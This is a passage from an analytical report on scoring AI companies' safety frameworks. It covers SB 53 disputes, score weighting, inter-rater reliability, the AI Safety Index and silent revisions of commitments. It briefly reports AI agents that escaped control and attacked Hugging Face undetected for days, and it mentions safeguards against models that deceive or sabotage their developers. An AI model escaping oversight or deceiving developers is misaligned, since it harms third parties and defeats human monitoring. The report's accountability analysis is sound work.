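In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made one of the first accusations under the law. It said OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the required safeguards. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, and at that level the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work.

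OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in its safety report on the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of whether a model could work alone for long periods and relied on proxies.

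Both the framework's wording and the evidence were in dispute. Even if everyone had agreed on what it meant, outsiders would have had to accept OpenAI's judgement that the model lacked the relevant ability. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered the incident, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers a mistake. The caption of Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws instead. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. If he wins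 on those grounds, companies could be liable for safety promises made anywhere, including in a blog post.

The complaint also shows how weak a company's word can be as evidence. By OpenAI's own account, it learned that its agents had escaped only when Hugging Face told it days later. A company can't truthfully report a failure it hasn't noticed, so level 1 evidence is only as good as the company's monitoring. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and was engaging constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has yet to test the allegations.

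### Whether liability encourages looser wording

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summed up SB 53 as a duty to adopt a safety plan "of your choice" and be honest about it. One objection to the law is that if the state can fine a company for breaking promises it wrote itself, the company's lawyers will advise it to promise less. For example, they will advise it to write "we may consider delaying a release", which is legally safer than "we will delay the release".

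The law does little to counter that pressure. Its exception for statements made in good faith doesn't cover breaches of the framework itself. A company that misses a precise deadline through an honest mistake has still failed to comply, although the penalty for a minor breach should be smaller. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, which gives cautious lawyers another reason to avoid firm wording.

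There is some evidence for the objection. OpenAI used the ambiguity of its framework as a defence, and other companies may conclude that ambiguous wording protects them. Anthropic's recent documents also fit the objection. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which keeps only the looser version of its security audit plans, first appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's most exact promises of 2026, the jailbreak goal and the 14-day wait, appeared in a separate roadmap and in its chief executive's essay. A company worried about liability might well arrange its promises this way, but Anthropic is only one company and may have had other reasons.

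Liability can't be the main cause of vague wording, because the vague wording came first. OpenAI published the disputed framework in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, and Meta had narrowed its own framework by March. The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the duty covers and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google. Companies probably worry more about a suit like Bonta's, which demands that OpenAI give up profits.

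A better test would compare the wording scores of companies that SB 53 covers with those of companies it doesn't, before and after January 2026. But there are only about a dozen frameworks, so the result would be suggestive at best.

Lawmakers could reduce the incentive for companies to say less without dropping the penalties. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law, and a minimum standard would stop companies from protecting themselves with vaguer commitments. Courts could also read an ambiguous term against the company that wrote it, as they often do with insurance policies. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex would then have been much weaker, because ambiguous wording would have made a judge more likely to adopt the Midas Project's reading.

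## Combining the scores and testing their reliability

Each commitment receives two marks, and a company may have dozens of commitments. Most readers will want a single figure they can use to compare companies. To produce one, the grader has to decide how much each mark counts and how to treat commitments that don't apply. Readers also need to know how often a second grader would have given the same marks, because changing a few marks can easily change a ranking.

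### Equal and expert weights

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company by the share on which it earned a point. Because every question counts equally, commitments with more questions have more weight. Public reporting has seven questions and makes up 23 percent of the total, while bounties for finding flaws have two and make up 7 percent. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, each would make up 12.5 percent. A company that did everything except report publicly would score 77 percent with equally weighted questions and 88 percent with equally weighted commitments.

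SaferAI gives more weight to what its researchers consider important. Its four areas count equally, but the weights inside each area differ, as a July 2025 set of ratings that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published shows. Classifying known risks makes up 40 percent of the risk identification area, and covering the dangers described in the research literature makes up half of that. The share of the total that depends on this one criterion is:

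0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.05, or 5 percent

A sound internal method for finding dangers nobody has listed yet counts for about half as much (0.25 × 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.70, or 2.5 percent). Someone who worries mainly about unforeseen dangers would want to swap the two weights.

Weights like these make the score partly a measure of ambition again, because graders' views of what matters most will probably depend on how dangerous they think AI is. To measure wording and verifiability, it seems better to count each commitment equally and publish the individual marks, so that readers can apply their own weights. Wang and colleagues released all 480 of their scores with a justification for each.

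SaferAI has another rule worth copying. When a company can reach the same goal in two ways, Stelling and colleagues sometimes use the higher mark. For example, a company that runs no robust evaluations itself can still get full marks by hiring outsiders who do.

### Averages and minimums

Averaging lets a strong area make up for a weak one, while taking the minimum judges each company by its weakest area. In SaferAI's results, Anthropic leads OpenAI on average, by 34 percent to 33. But Anthropic's weakest area scored 21 percent and OpenAI's scored 28, so OpenAI leads Anthropic on the minimum. xAI falls much further, from joint eighth of the twelve companies on average to joint last on the minimum, because it scored 5 percent for its safeguards.

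There is a good argument for using the minimum score, because an excellent test does little good if the safeguard it should trigger is missing. But the minimum depends on a single mark, so one grader's mistake can change a company's result. It also barely separates companies when the items are narrow. No company scored above 10 percent for looking for unlisted dangers, so a minimum across all 65 criteria would put all twelve companies within ten points of one another. Graders can avoid both problems by publishing the average alongside the score for the weakest area.

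### Wording and verifiability together

The same question arises on a smaller scale with the two marks for each commitment. The table shows the marks from the previous two sections as percentages, along with their average and their product.

| Commitment | Wording | Verifiability | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework promise (Seoul) | 86% | 67% | 76% | 57% |
| Compute promise (OpenAI) | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
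| 14-day wait (Anthropic) | 86% | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| 2x threshold (Google DeepMind) | 43% | 33% | 38% | 14% |
| Trust and safety clause (White House) | 43% | 0% | 21% | 0% |

The framework promise ranks first by both the average and the product, but the order of the other four changes. OpenAI's compute promise is second by the average but ties for last with the trust and safety clause by the product. The 2x threshold moves from fourth by the average to second by the product, although its wording is among the weakest of the five.

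The average also depends on counting the two marks equally. If wording counted for less than about 44 percent of the total, the 2x threshold would overtake the 14-day wait, and below about 37 percent the threshold would overtake the compute promise too. If wording counted for more than about 82 percent, the compute promise would come first.

Multiplying the two scores makes some sense for a reader who only wants to know how much to rely on a commitment, since exact wording is little help if nobody can check whether the company kept its promise. But the product hides differences that matter. The 14-day wait and the trust and safety clause both score zero, although outside access could raise the wait to full marks for verifiability and would not help the clause.

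Multiplying also treats the levels as quantities, although they only show order. Level 2 is better than level 1, but not twice as good. If the four levels were numbered 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, the compute promise would score 25 percent on the product and move back into second place, with no change in the evidence. The ranking by average would stay the same.

Graders should report the two scores side by side. If one company had made all five promises, it would score 71 percent for wording and 20 percent for verifiability. Averaging the scores gives 46 percent, and multiplying them gives 14 percent. A reader couldn't tell from either combined figure that the company writes fairly clear promises but lets outsiders check very few of them. Anyone who wants to test whether vague wording predicts broken promises will also need the wording score on its own.

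### Promises that do not apply

Half of the companies that signed the White House commitments had no image or audio models, so the promise to watermark such content asked very little of them. Wang and colleagues gave these companies full marks. As a result, watermarking had the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92.2 percent. For the eight companies that did have such models, the paper gives an average of 83.9 percent. (The individual scores work out at 84.4: full marks for six companies, three points out of four for Stability AI and none for Apple.)

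The effect on a single company can be larger. Suppose a company earns 11 points out of 30, or 37 percent, and four of those points are for watermarking content it doesn't produce. If the grader drops those four questions, the company has 7 points out of 26, or 27 percent. If the grader scores them as failures, it has 7 out of 30, or 23 percent. Dropping them is the fairest of the three options, as long as the grader also publishes how many questions remain, because a company with very few applicable promises could get a high score by keeping two or three.

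Graders should drop individual questions rather than whole commitments. For example, one of the four watermarking questions asks whether the company works with others in the industry on a technical standard, which a company that makes only text models could do.

The study scored the protection of model weights less generously. Eleven companies got zero, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment seems inappropriate for signatories that largely don't develop models. A company could therefore get full marks for one promise that hardly applied to it and zero for another. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments address each commitment to the companies it suits, which would establish which commitments apply to a company before it is scored.

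In AI frameworks, the most common case is a safeguard that no model has yet triggered. Graders can still score the promise's wording and verifiability from the text, but they have to wait to score its delivery. If a company has published no framework at all, graders should record the framework as missing, not as inapplicable.

### How often two scorers agree

Two researchers on the White House study independently scored all 480 pairs of company and question. They gave the same score on 363, or 75.6 percent, which Wang and colleagues describe as "substantial agreement". The whole team then discussed the other 117 and settled on a final score for each.

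Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, because two people who toss coins will agree on half of all yes-or-no questions. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, measures how far scorers got beyond chance as a share of how far they could have got:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The final scores gave companies a point on about 53 percent of questions. If each scorer did the same, both would give a point by chance 0.53 × 0.53 = 28 percent of the time, and both would withhold it 0.47 × 0.47 = 22 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 50 percent, and kappa is:

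(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

On the most common scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. The result doesn't depend much on the assumption, since kappa would be 0.49 if both scorers had given the point 60 percent of the time. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a study of how language models behave under pressure to make a profit, reports very similar figures, with two human annotators agreeing on 76 percent of 100 cases, for a kappa of 0.56.

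Moderate agreement is respectable for questions as loose as whether a company "advances privacy". Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous commitments, and they refined their criteria while resolving it, so two new scorers using the finished criteria might agree more often. But the original scorers initially disagreed on about seven of each company's 30 questions, and each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. A lead of one or two points could easily come from how the team settled a few of those disagreements.

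Agreement can also vary widely between criteria, which an overall kappa doesn't show. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), which tests how well models refuse requests from people who may be in distress, two annotators rated 50 responses on four criteria. Kappa was 0.85 for whether the model refused and 0.89 for whether it pointed to outside help, but only 0.20 for whether the refusal was psychologically grounded and 0.29 for whether it was relevant. Similarly, graders of commitments will probably agree closely on whether a sentence contains a date and much less on whether its action is recognisable. They should therefore publish a kappa for each of the six parts of the wording checklist and another for verifiability.

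On scales with several steps, the usual kappa treats even a small difference between two scores as a complete disagreement, while a weighted kappa gives partial credit for scores that are close together. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, the two annotators had an unweighted kappa of 0.56 and a weighted kappa of 0.81, so most of their disagreements were small. Weighted kappa suits the verifiability scale, where scorers will often hesitate between levels 1 and 2.

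### Language models as scorers

Zhu used a language model to code 710 commitments and then checked the coding's reliability in two ways. The same model repeated the whole task three times without seeing its earlier answers, and two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, coded a sample of 50 commitments. Both checks measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

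| What the models judged | Three repeat runs, compared with one another | Two other models, compared with Zhu's final codes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a change was material | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.94 and 1.00 |
| What happened to the commitment, such as weakened or removed | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.92 and 0.92 |
| Whether the company had announced the change, partly announced it or said nothing | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

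Reliability is excellent in the first two rows. It is weaker in the last, and the two other models fall below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Nearly all of their disagreement was over whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The sample had only 33 relevant cases, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

The silent revision rate depends on that judgement. Zhu re-examined every commitment on which a repeat run had disagreed, and moved many from "silent" to "partially announced". The share of material changes that companies had not mentioned at all fell from 53 to 30 percent. The stricter rate, which also counts partial announcements as silent, fell only from 67 to 64 percent.

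One of Zhu's checks also shows why graders should publish raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figure. When fresh copies of the model recoded 249 disputed commitments, they agreed with Zhu on whether the change was material 93 percent of the time, but alpha was only 0.43. Nearly all the changes in that group were material, so two coders who answered "material" almost every time would agree about 87 percent of the time by chance. With so little room above chance, a few disagreements lower alpha sharply.

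The larger weakness, which Zhu acknowledges, is that no human coded the commitments independently. All the models are from Anthropic's Claude family and followed a codebook that Zhu wrote, so they may misread commitments in the same ways. High agreement among them is good evidence that the instructions are clear, but much weaker evidence that the coding is correct.

Models can agree quite closely with human annotators on some tasks. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, a panel of models agreed with one annotator on 76 percent of cases and with the other on 90 percent, at least as often as the annotators agreed with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found similar agreement on 80 examples of safe and unsafe model output. But the model in *PsychoSafe* gave higher marks than both annotators for psychological grounding, so good results on one question don't show that a model will be reliable on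 another.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which maps the AI risks that insurance policies cover, three people coded each item separately from the same evidence. Models helped them find sources and check for consistency, but no model's answer counted as a vote. If discussion didn't settle a disagreement, the coders chose the more conservative answer. A similar method would suit safety frameworks. Two people could separately score a random 50 commitments, which would probably take a day or two, and give the lower score where they can't agree.

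### The AI Safety Index

The best-known grades for AI companies come from expert judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

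The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts in AI and AI governance then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew well. They could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

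| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Safety frameworks domain | SaferAI's framework score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | Not scored |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | Not scored |
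| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Not scored |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI missed the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ by 0.02, and the report gives it a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text. The institute records the C as a fall from the C+ in the previous edition. A new reviewer had joined the panel in the meantime, which could account for a change of that size.

Nobody outside the institute can check how closely the reviewers agreed, because it keeps their individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may help the reviewers be frank, but the institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without revealing who gave which. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grades consistent.

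Mistral, which came last, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalises open-source work. Mistral publishes the weights of its models, so the businesses that use them decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. It also argued that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

At least one indicator supports the complaint. It measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. A company that has publicly released a model's weights can hardly prevent that. An index of how much danger a company creates should still include the indicator, since removable safeguards are dangerous, but a score for how clearly a company makes promises should leave it out unless the company has promised such protection.

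The objection can't explain most of Mistral's result, though. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but still hasn't published a framework, and it didn't answer the survey. Doing both would have been as easy for an open-weight developer as for anyone else. Alibaba and Z.ai, which also release the weights of many of their models, both scored higher. Mistral's grade can't be recalculated without the disputed indicators, because reviewers graded whole domains and used no fixed weights.

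Mistral has a stronger argument on existential safety, where six of the nine companies got an F. Axios notes that the institute has long called for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Reviewers who thought such risks were unlikely would probably have graded that domain differently or left it out.

### Why the indexes disagree

SaferAI scores Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind, at 21 percent to 20. The AI Safety Index scores Google DeepMind well above Meta, as does Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5.

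Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each index covers. They scored only the frameworks, and Meta's has firmer promises about modelling threats and monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two indexes also count work such as safety research and model cards. A company can therefore score better on its conduct than on its promises, or the reverse, and a reader interested in commitments should give more weight to SaferAI's result.

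A one-point lead is also too small to mean much. If SaferAI gave risk treatment, where Google DeepMind did better, 40 percent of the weight and the other areas 20 percent each, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22 to 21. Changing a single mark could reverse the order too. On a criterion worth 5 percent of the total, moving from 25 to 50 adds 1.25 points to a company's score, and Stelling and colleagues concede that the line between those two marks isn't always sharp. They reviewed one another's marks until few disagreements remained, but they don't report how often two people scoring separately would have agreed.

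Semafor reported that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in SaferAI's October 2024 ratings, before Meta overtook it. The reversal may be partly due to a change in the evidence SaferAI counted. Its first round included all public documents, including research papers, while its later work included only frameworks.

The safety frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index should be the closest match to SaferAI's study, because it uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence. Even there, the reviewers graded Google DeepMind (C) slightly above Meta (C-). They may have weighed the same evidence differently. But both companies revised their frameworks in 2026, after SaferAI had scored the earlier versions, so the two groups may have graded different versions.

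## Scoring again when the text changes

Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 90 percent for how often it tests its models, because the company aimed to test them every quarter. In July 2026, Naver published version 2.0 of its framework, which replaces the quarterly goal with an assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards. The 90 percent score therefore applies only to the earlier version.

Six of the twelve companies that SaferAI graded in 2025 have since replaced the text it graded, so their marks have the same problem. The table gives the latest version of each framework in Zhu's collection as of September 2026. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

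| Company | Latest version | Date | Still the text that SaferAI graded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No |
| Naver | 2.0 | 7 July 2026 | No |
| xAI | June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | No |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | No |
| Meta | 2 | 7 April 2026 | No |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | February 2026 | No |
| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Yes, but OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it |
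| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Nvidia | First versions | February 2025 | Yes |
| Magic | 1.0 | July 2024 | Yes |

A score therefore applies to one dated version of a text, and graders should publish the version and date next to it. They should also keep the old scores, because a grader who later checks whether the commitments were kept will need the scores for the version in force at the time.

When a company revises its framework, a grader has to follow each commitment from the old text to the new one, because scoring the new version from scratch isn't enough to show what changed. Suppose a framework has ten commitments that average 4 out of 7 for wording. If the company deletes one that scored 2, the other nine average 4.2, and its grade improves although it has promised less.

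### Matching the old text to the new

Zhu worked out a procedure for this, which has four steps:

1. For each commitment in the old version, find the passage in the new version that deals with the same subject, even if the company has reworded or renumbered it.
2. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters who must act, what the commitment covers, the threshold or trigger, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result.
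3. Search the new version for commitments with no counterpart in the old one.
4. Read the company's own account of the revision, and nothing else, to see whether it reveals each material change.

The first three steps give every commitment one of six outcomes.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Kept | 56 of the 61 commitments that Zhu traced from Anthropic's version 3.0 to 3.1 |
| Strengthened | Google DeepMind's higher security standard for misuse risks, in version 3.1 |
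| Weakened | Microsoft's review of its framework, once every six months and now at least every twelve |
| Removed | Anthropic's promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards |
| Moved | Anthropic's security audit plans, which survive in looser form in a separate document |
| Added | Google DeepMind's threshold for models that manipulate people, in version 3.0 |

The fourth step sorts the material changes by whether the company announced them. A change is announced if a reader of the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying what happened to it. For instance, Microsoft's changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that reviews would become less frequent. A change is silent if the account doesn't refer to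 it.

### How much companies reveal

Zhu applied the procedure to 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which leaves eight pairs for measuring the silent revision rate. There are two forms of the rate:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

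Google DeepMind made 32 material changes when it moved from version 2.0 to 3.0 in September 2025. It announced 8, partly announced 11 and did not mention 13. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as unannounced, which gives (13 + 11) / 32, or 75 percent. The lenient rate counts only the changes the company did not mention, which gives 13 / 32, or 41 percent.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
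|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
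| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 187 | 54 | 151 | 64% | 30% |

Companies left 64 percent of the 392 changes unannounced on the strict reading, which requires a full announcement, and 30 percent on the lenient one, which accepts a partial announcement. The gap is large because companies often describe a revision by theme, for example by saying that requirements have become less prescriptive, so a reader knows roughly where to look but still has to compare the two texts. The strict rate seems the better guide for someone who relies on a particular promise, but unlike the lenient rate, it depends on a coder's judgement about whether an announcement was full or partial.

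Longer accounts were not much more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet two-thirds of the changes were still silent on the strict reading. The rate of silent changes tended to fall as companies listed more separate items (a rank correlation of −0.58, against −0.24 for length in words), but eight pairs are too few to draw firm conclusions from either figure.

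A redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, solves most of the problem. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. In the one redlined revision Zhu traced, from 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's prose summaries omitted two of them on the strict reading. But a redline doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones, and six of the fifteen passages marked in that revision were purely editorial.

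### Whether companies mostly weaken their promises

Zhu found that companies had weakened, removed or moved 230 (75 percent) of the 306 old commitments that changed materially across all twelve pairs. When a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. Without those mixed cases, the share is only slightly lower, at 70 percent.

The 75 percent figure excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. Counting those, there were about 480 material changes, and the 230 that loosened a commitment were 48 percent of them. Companies therefore loosened existing commitments about as often as they strengthened them or added new ones.

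Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 75 percent is more relevant to someone deciding whether to rely on an existing promise. The 48 percent better describes the revisions as a whole, although it counts every addition equally, so a new sentence saying a company "may" do something offsets the loss of a firm promise. Meta's 2026 rewrite accounts for a third of the additions. The count of Naver's additions is probably too high, because its 2024 framework is public only as a summary.

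Companies were also less open about weakening promises than strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings and 62 percent of additions. The pattern held in seven of the eight pairs, though some comparisons rest on very few cases. OpenAI, for example, had only two strengthenings.

On the lenient reading, the rates are almost the same, at 33 percent for weakenings and 30 percent for strengthenings. Companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but to describe a change more plainly when it reflects well on them. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since changelog writers may just be keen on the new measures they worked on.

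### Google DeepMind's 2x threshold

The 2x threshold is one of the 11 partly announced changes in Google DeepMind's version 3.0. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, it reaches the threshold if it "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

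The threshold no longer earns a point on the wording checklist, because two people could easily disagree about what "substantially" means. The other marks stay the same, so the total falls from 3 to 2. The verifiability score stays at 1, since outsiders still have to rely on the company's account.

The one-point drop understates the change because the rewrite also loosened the threshold in two ways the checklist doesn't measure. The old baseline was fixed, but "historical rates" could mean the rates of any period, including a recent one in which AI was already speeding up research. Google DeepMind also dropped "can", which excludes a model that could double the pace of research but that nobody has yet used to do so. The threshold therefore no longer triggers safeguards before the acceleration happens, as the old wording could have.

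A reader of the company's announcement would probably have expected the opposite. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions of these thresholds to identify the most critical threats. They did not mention dropping the figure.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training and/or delay the release of new models whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. It began to weaken that promise in the first major revision, version 2.0 in October 2024, where it committed instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if required safeguards were not ready. Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account.

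Version 2.2 still contained some firm promises. Anthropic would pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed stricter protection against theft, and would not resume until that protection was in place. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this unconditional promise. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

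The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds a second case. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay its own work until it matches them. Anthropic does not promise to delay when a competitor is level with it and has weak safeguards, which is when a pause would hurt it most.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite:

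- **Unclear tests.** Its models pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
- **Slow governments.** It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, and this had mostly not happened.
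- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

These rest on the argument that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided this would betray the spirit of the policy.

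Critics of the change have some good replies. The AI Safety Index faulted companies for weakening their pledges to pause, and Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. Companies could all loosen their promises because they think others might, even if none has behaved badly yet. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears, in which one company pauses and less careful ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen".

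Anthropic's reasons also vary in quality. Running the tests did teach it how ambiguous they are, but it already had competitors in 2023 and could have foreseen then that governments might be slow. However, earlier versions of the policy warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, so careful readers should not have treated the promise as unconditional.

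The wording checklist doesn't register any of this.

| Part | 2x threshold, version 2.0 | 2x threshold, version 3.0 | Pause promise, version 2.2 | Pause promise, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Date | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obligation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **3** | **2** | **5** | **5** |

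The old and new pause promises both name Anthropic, a recognisable action and the models concerned, and both use "will". A strict scorer might deduct points because the new one says Anthropic will delay "as needed", but its wording is otherwise about as specific as before. The new promise is less ambitious because it applies in far fewer situations, and graders deliberately leave ambition out of the wording score. Recording each commitment's outcome as well as its score keeps a loss like this from going unnoticed.

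Version 3.0 did improve verifiability. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and in some circumstances to give outside experts a nearly complete copy and let them publish their disagreements. These promises could raise some commitments from level 1 to level 3.

Anthropic has also slowed down without having promised to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.1 of the policy explicitly left Anthropic free to pause whenever it saw fit. It is equally free to resume, so the pause shouldn't affect the policy's score.

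### Telling learning from retreat

A weakened commitment isn't always a bad sign, because companies need to revise rules that they wrote before they understood the risks. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from retreat unless companies publish a list of changes with reasons. A grader still has to judge those reasons, and it helps to ask whether the company learned something after it wrote the old rule and whether the new rule is as exact as the old one.

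Anthropic's testing interval passes on both counts. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had encouraged rushed tests. Anthropic reported the lapse itself, gave a plausible reason for the change and set a new deadline that is just as clear to outsiders, though moving a deadline after missing it may look suspicious.

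Anthropic's threshold for automated research changed in a different way from the 2x threshold. Version 3.0 described AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. This arguably makes the threshold harder to reach, but Anthropic explained the change and kept the number. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Google DeepMind may have run into the same difficulty, but it removed the number without saying so.

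xAI made a similar change in June 2026, with no explanation at all. Its framework had accepted a model for release only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The new version refers instead to unspecified criteria with "a margin of security". The old standard was a low one, but anyone with access to the model could have checked it.

A company can also announce its biggest retreats and leave out smaller ones. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but that under its April 2025 framework it would consider releasing "high" risk models with safeguards, and even "critical" ones if a rival had already released a similar model. OpenAI listed the clause about rivals in its changelog, but none of the changelog's twelve items mentioned that it had dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside researchers and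 governments to test its models. The only remaining clause on outside testing leaves it to OpenAI's discretion.

Some revisions are plainly improvements. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 added lower thresholds that prompt action before a model reaches the critical ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, notes that it also raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Zhu found that weakenings were a minority of the changes to old commitments in only three of the twelve revisions, including version 3.1.

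### What the law requires when a framework changes

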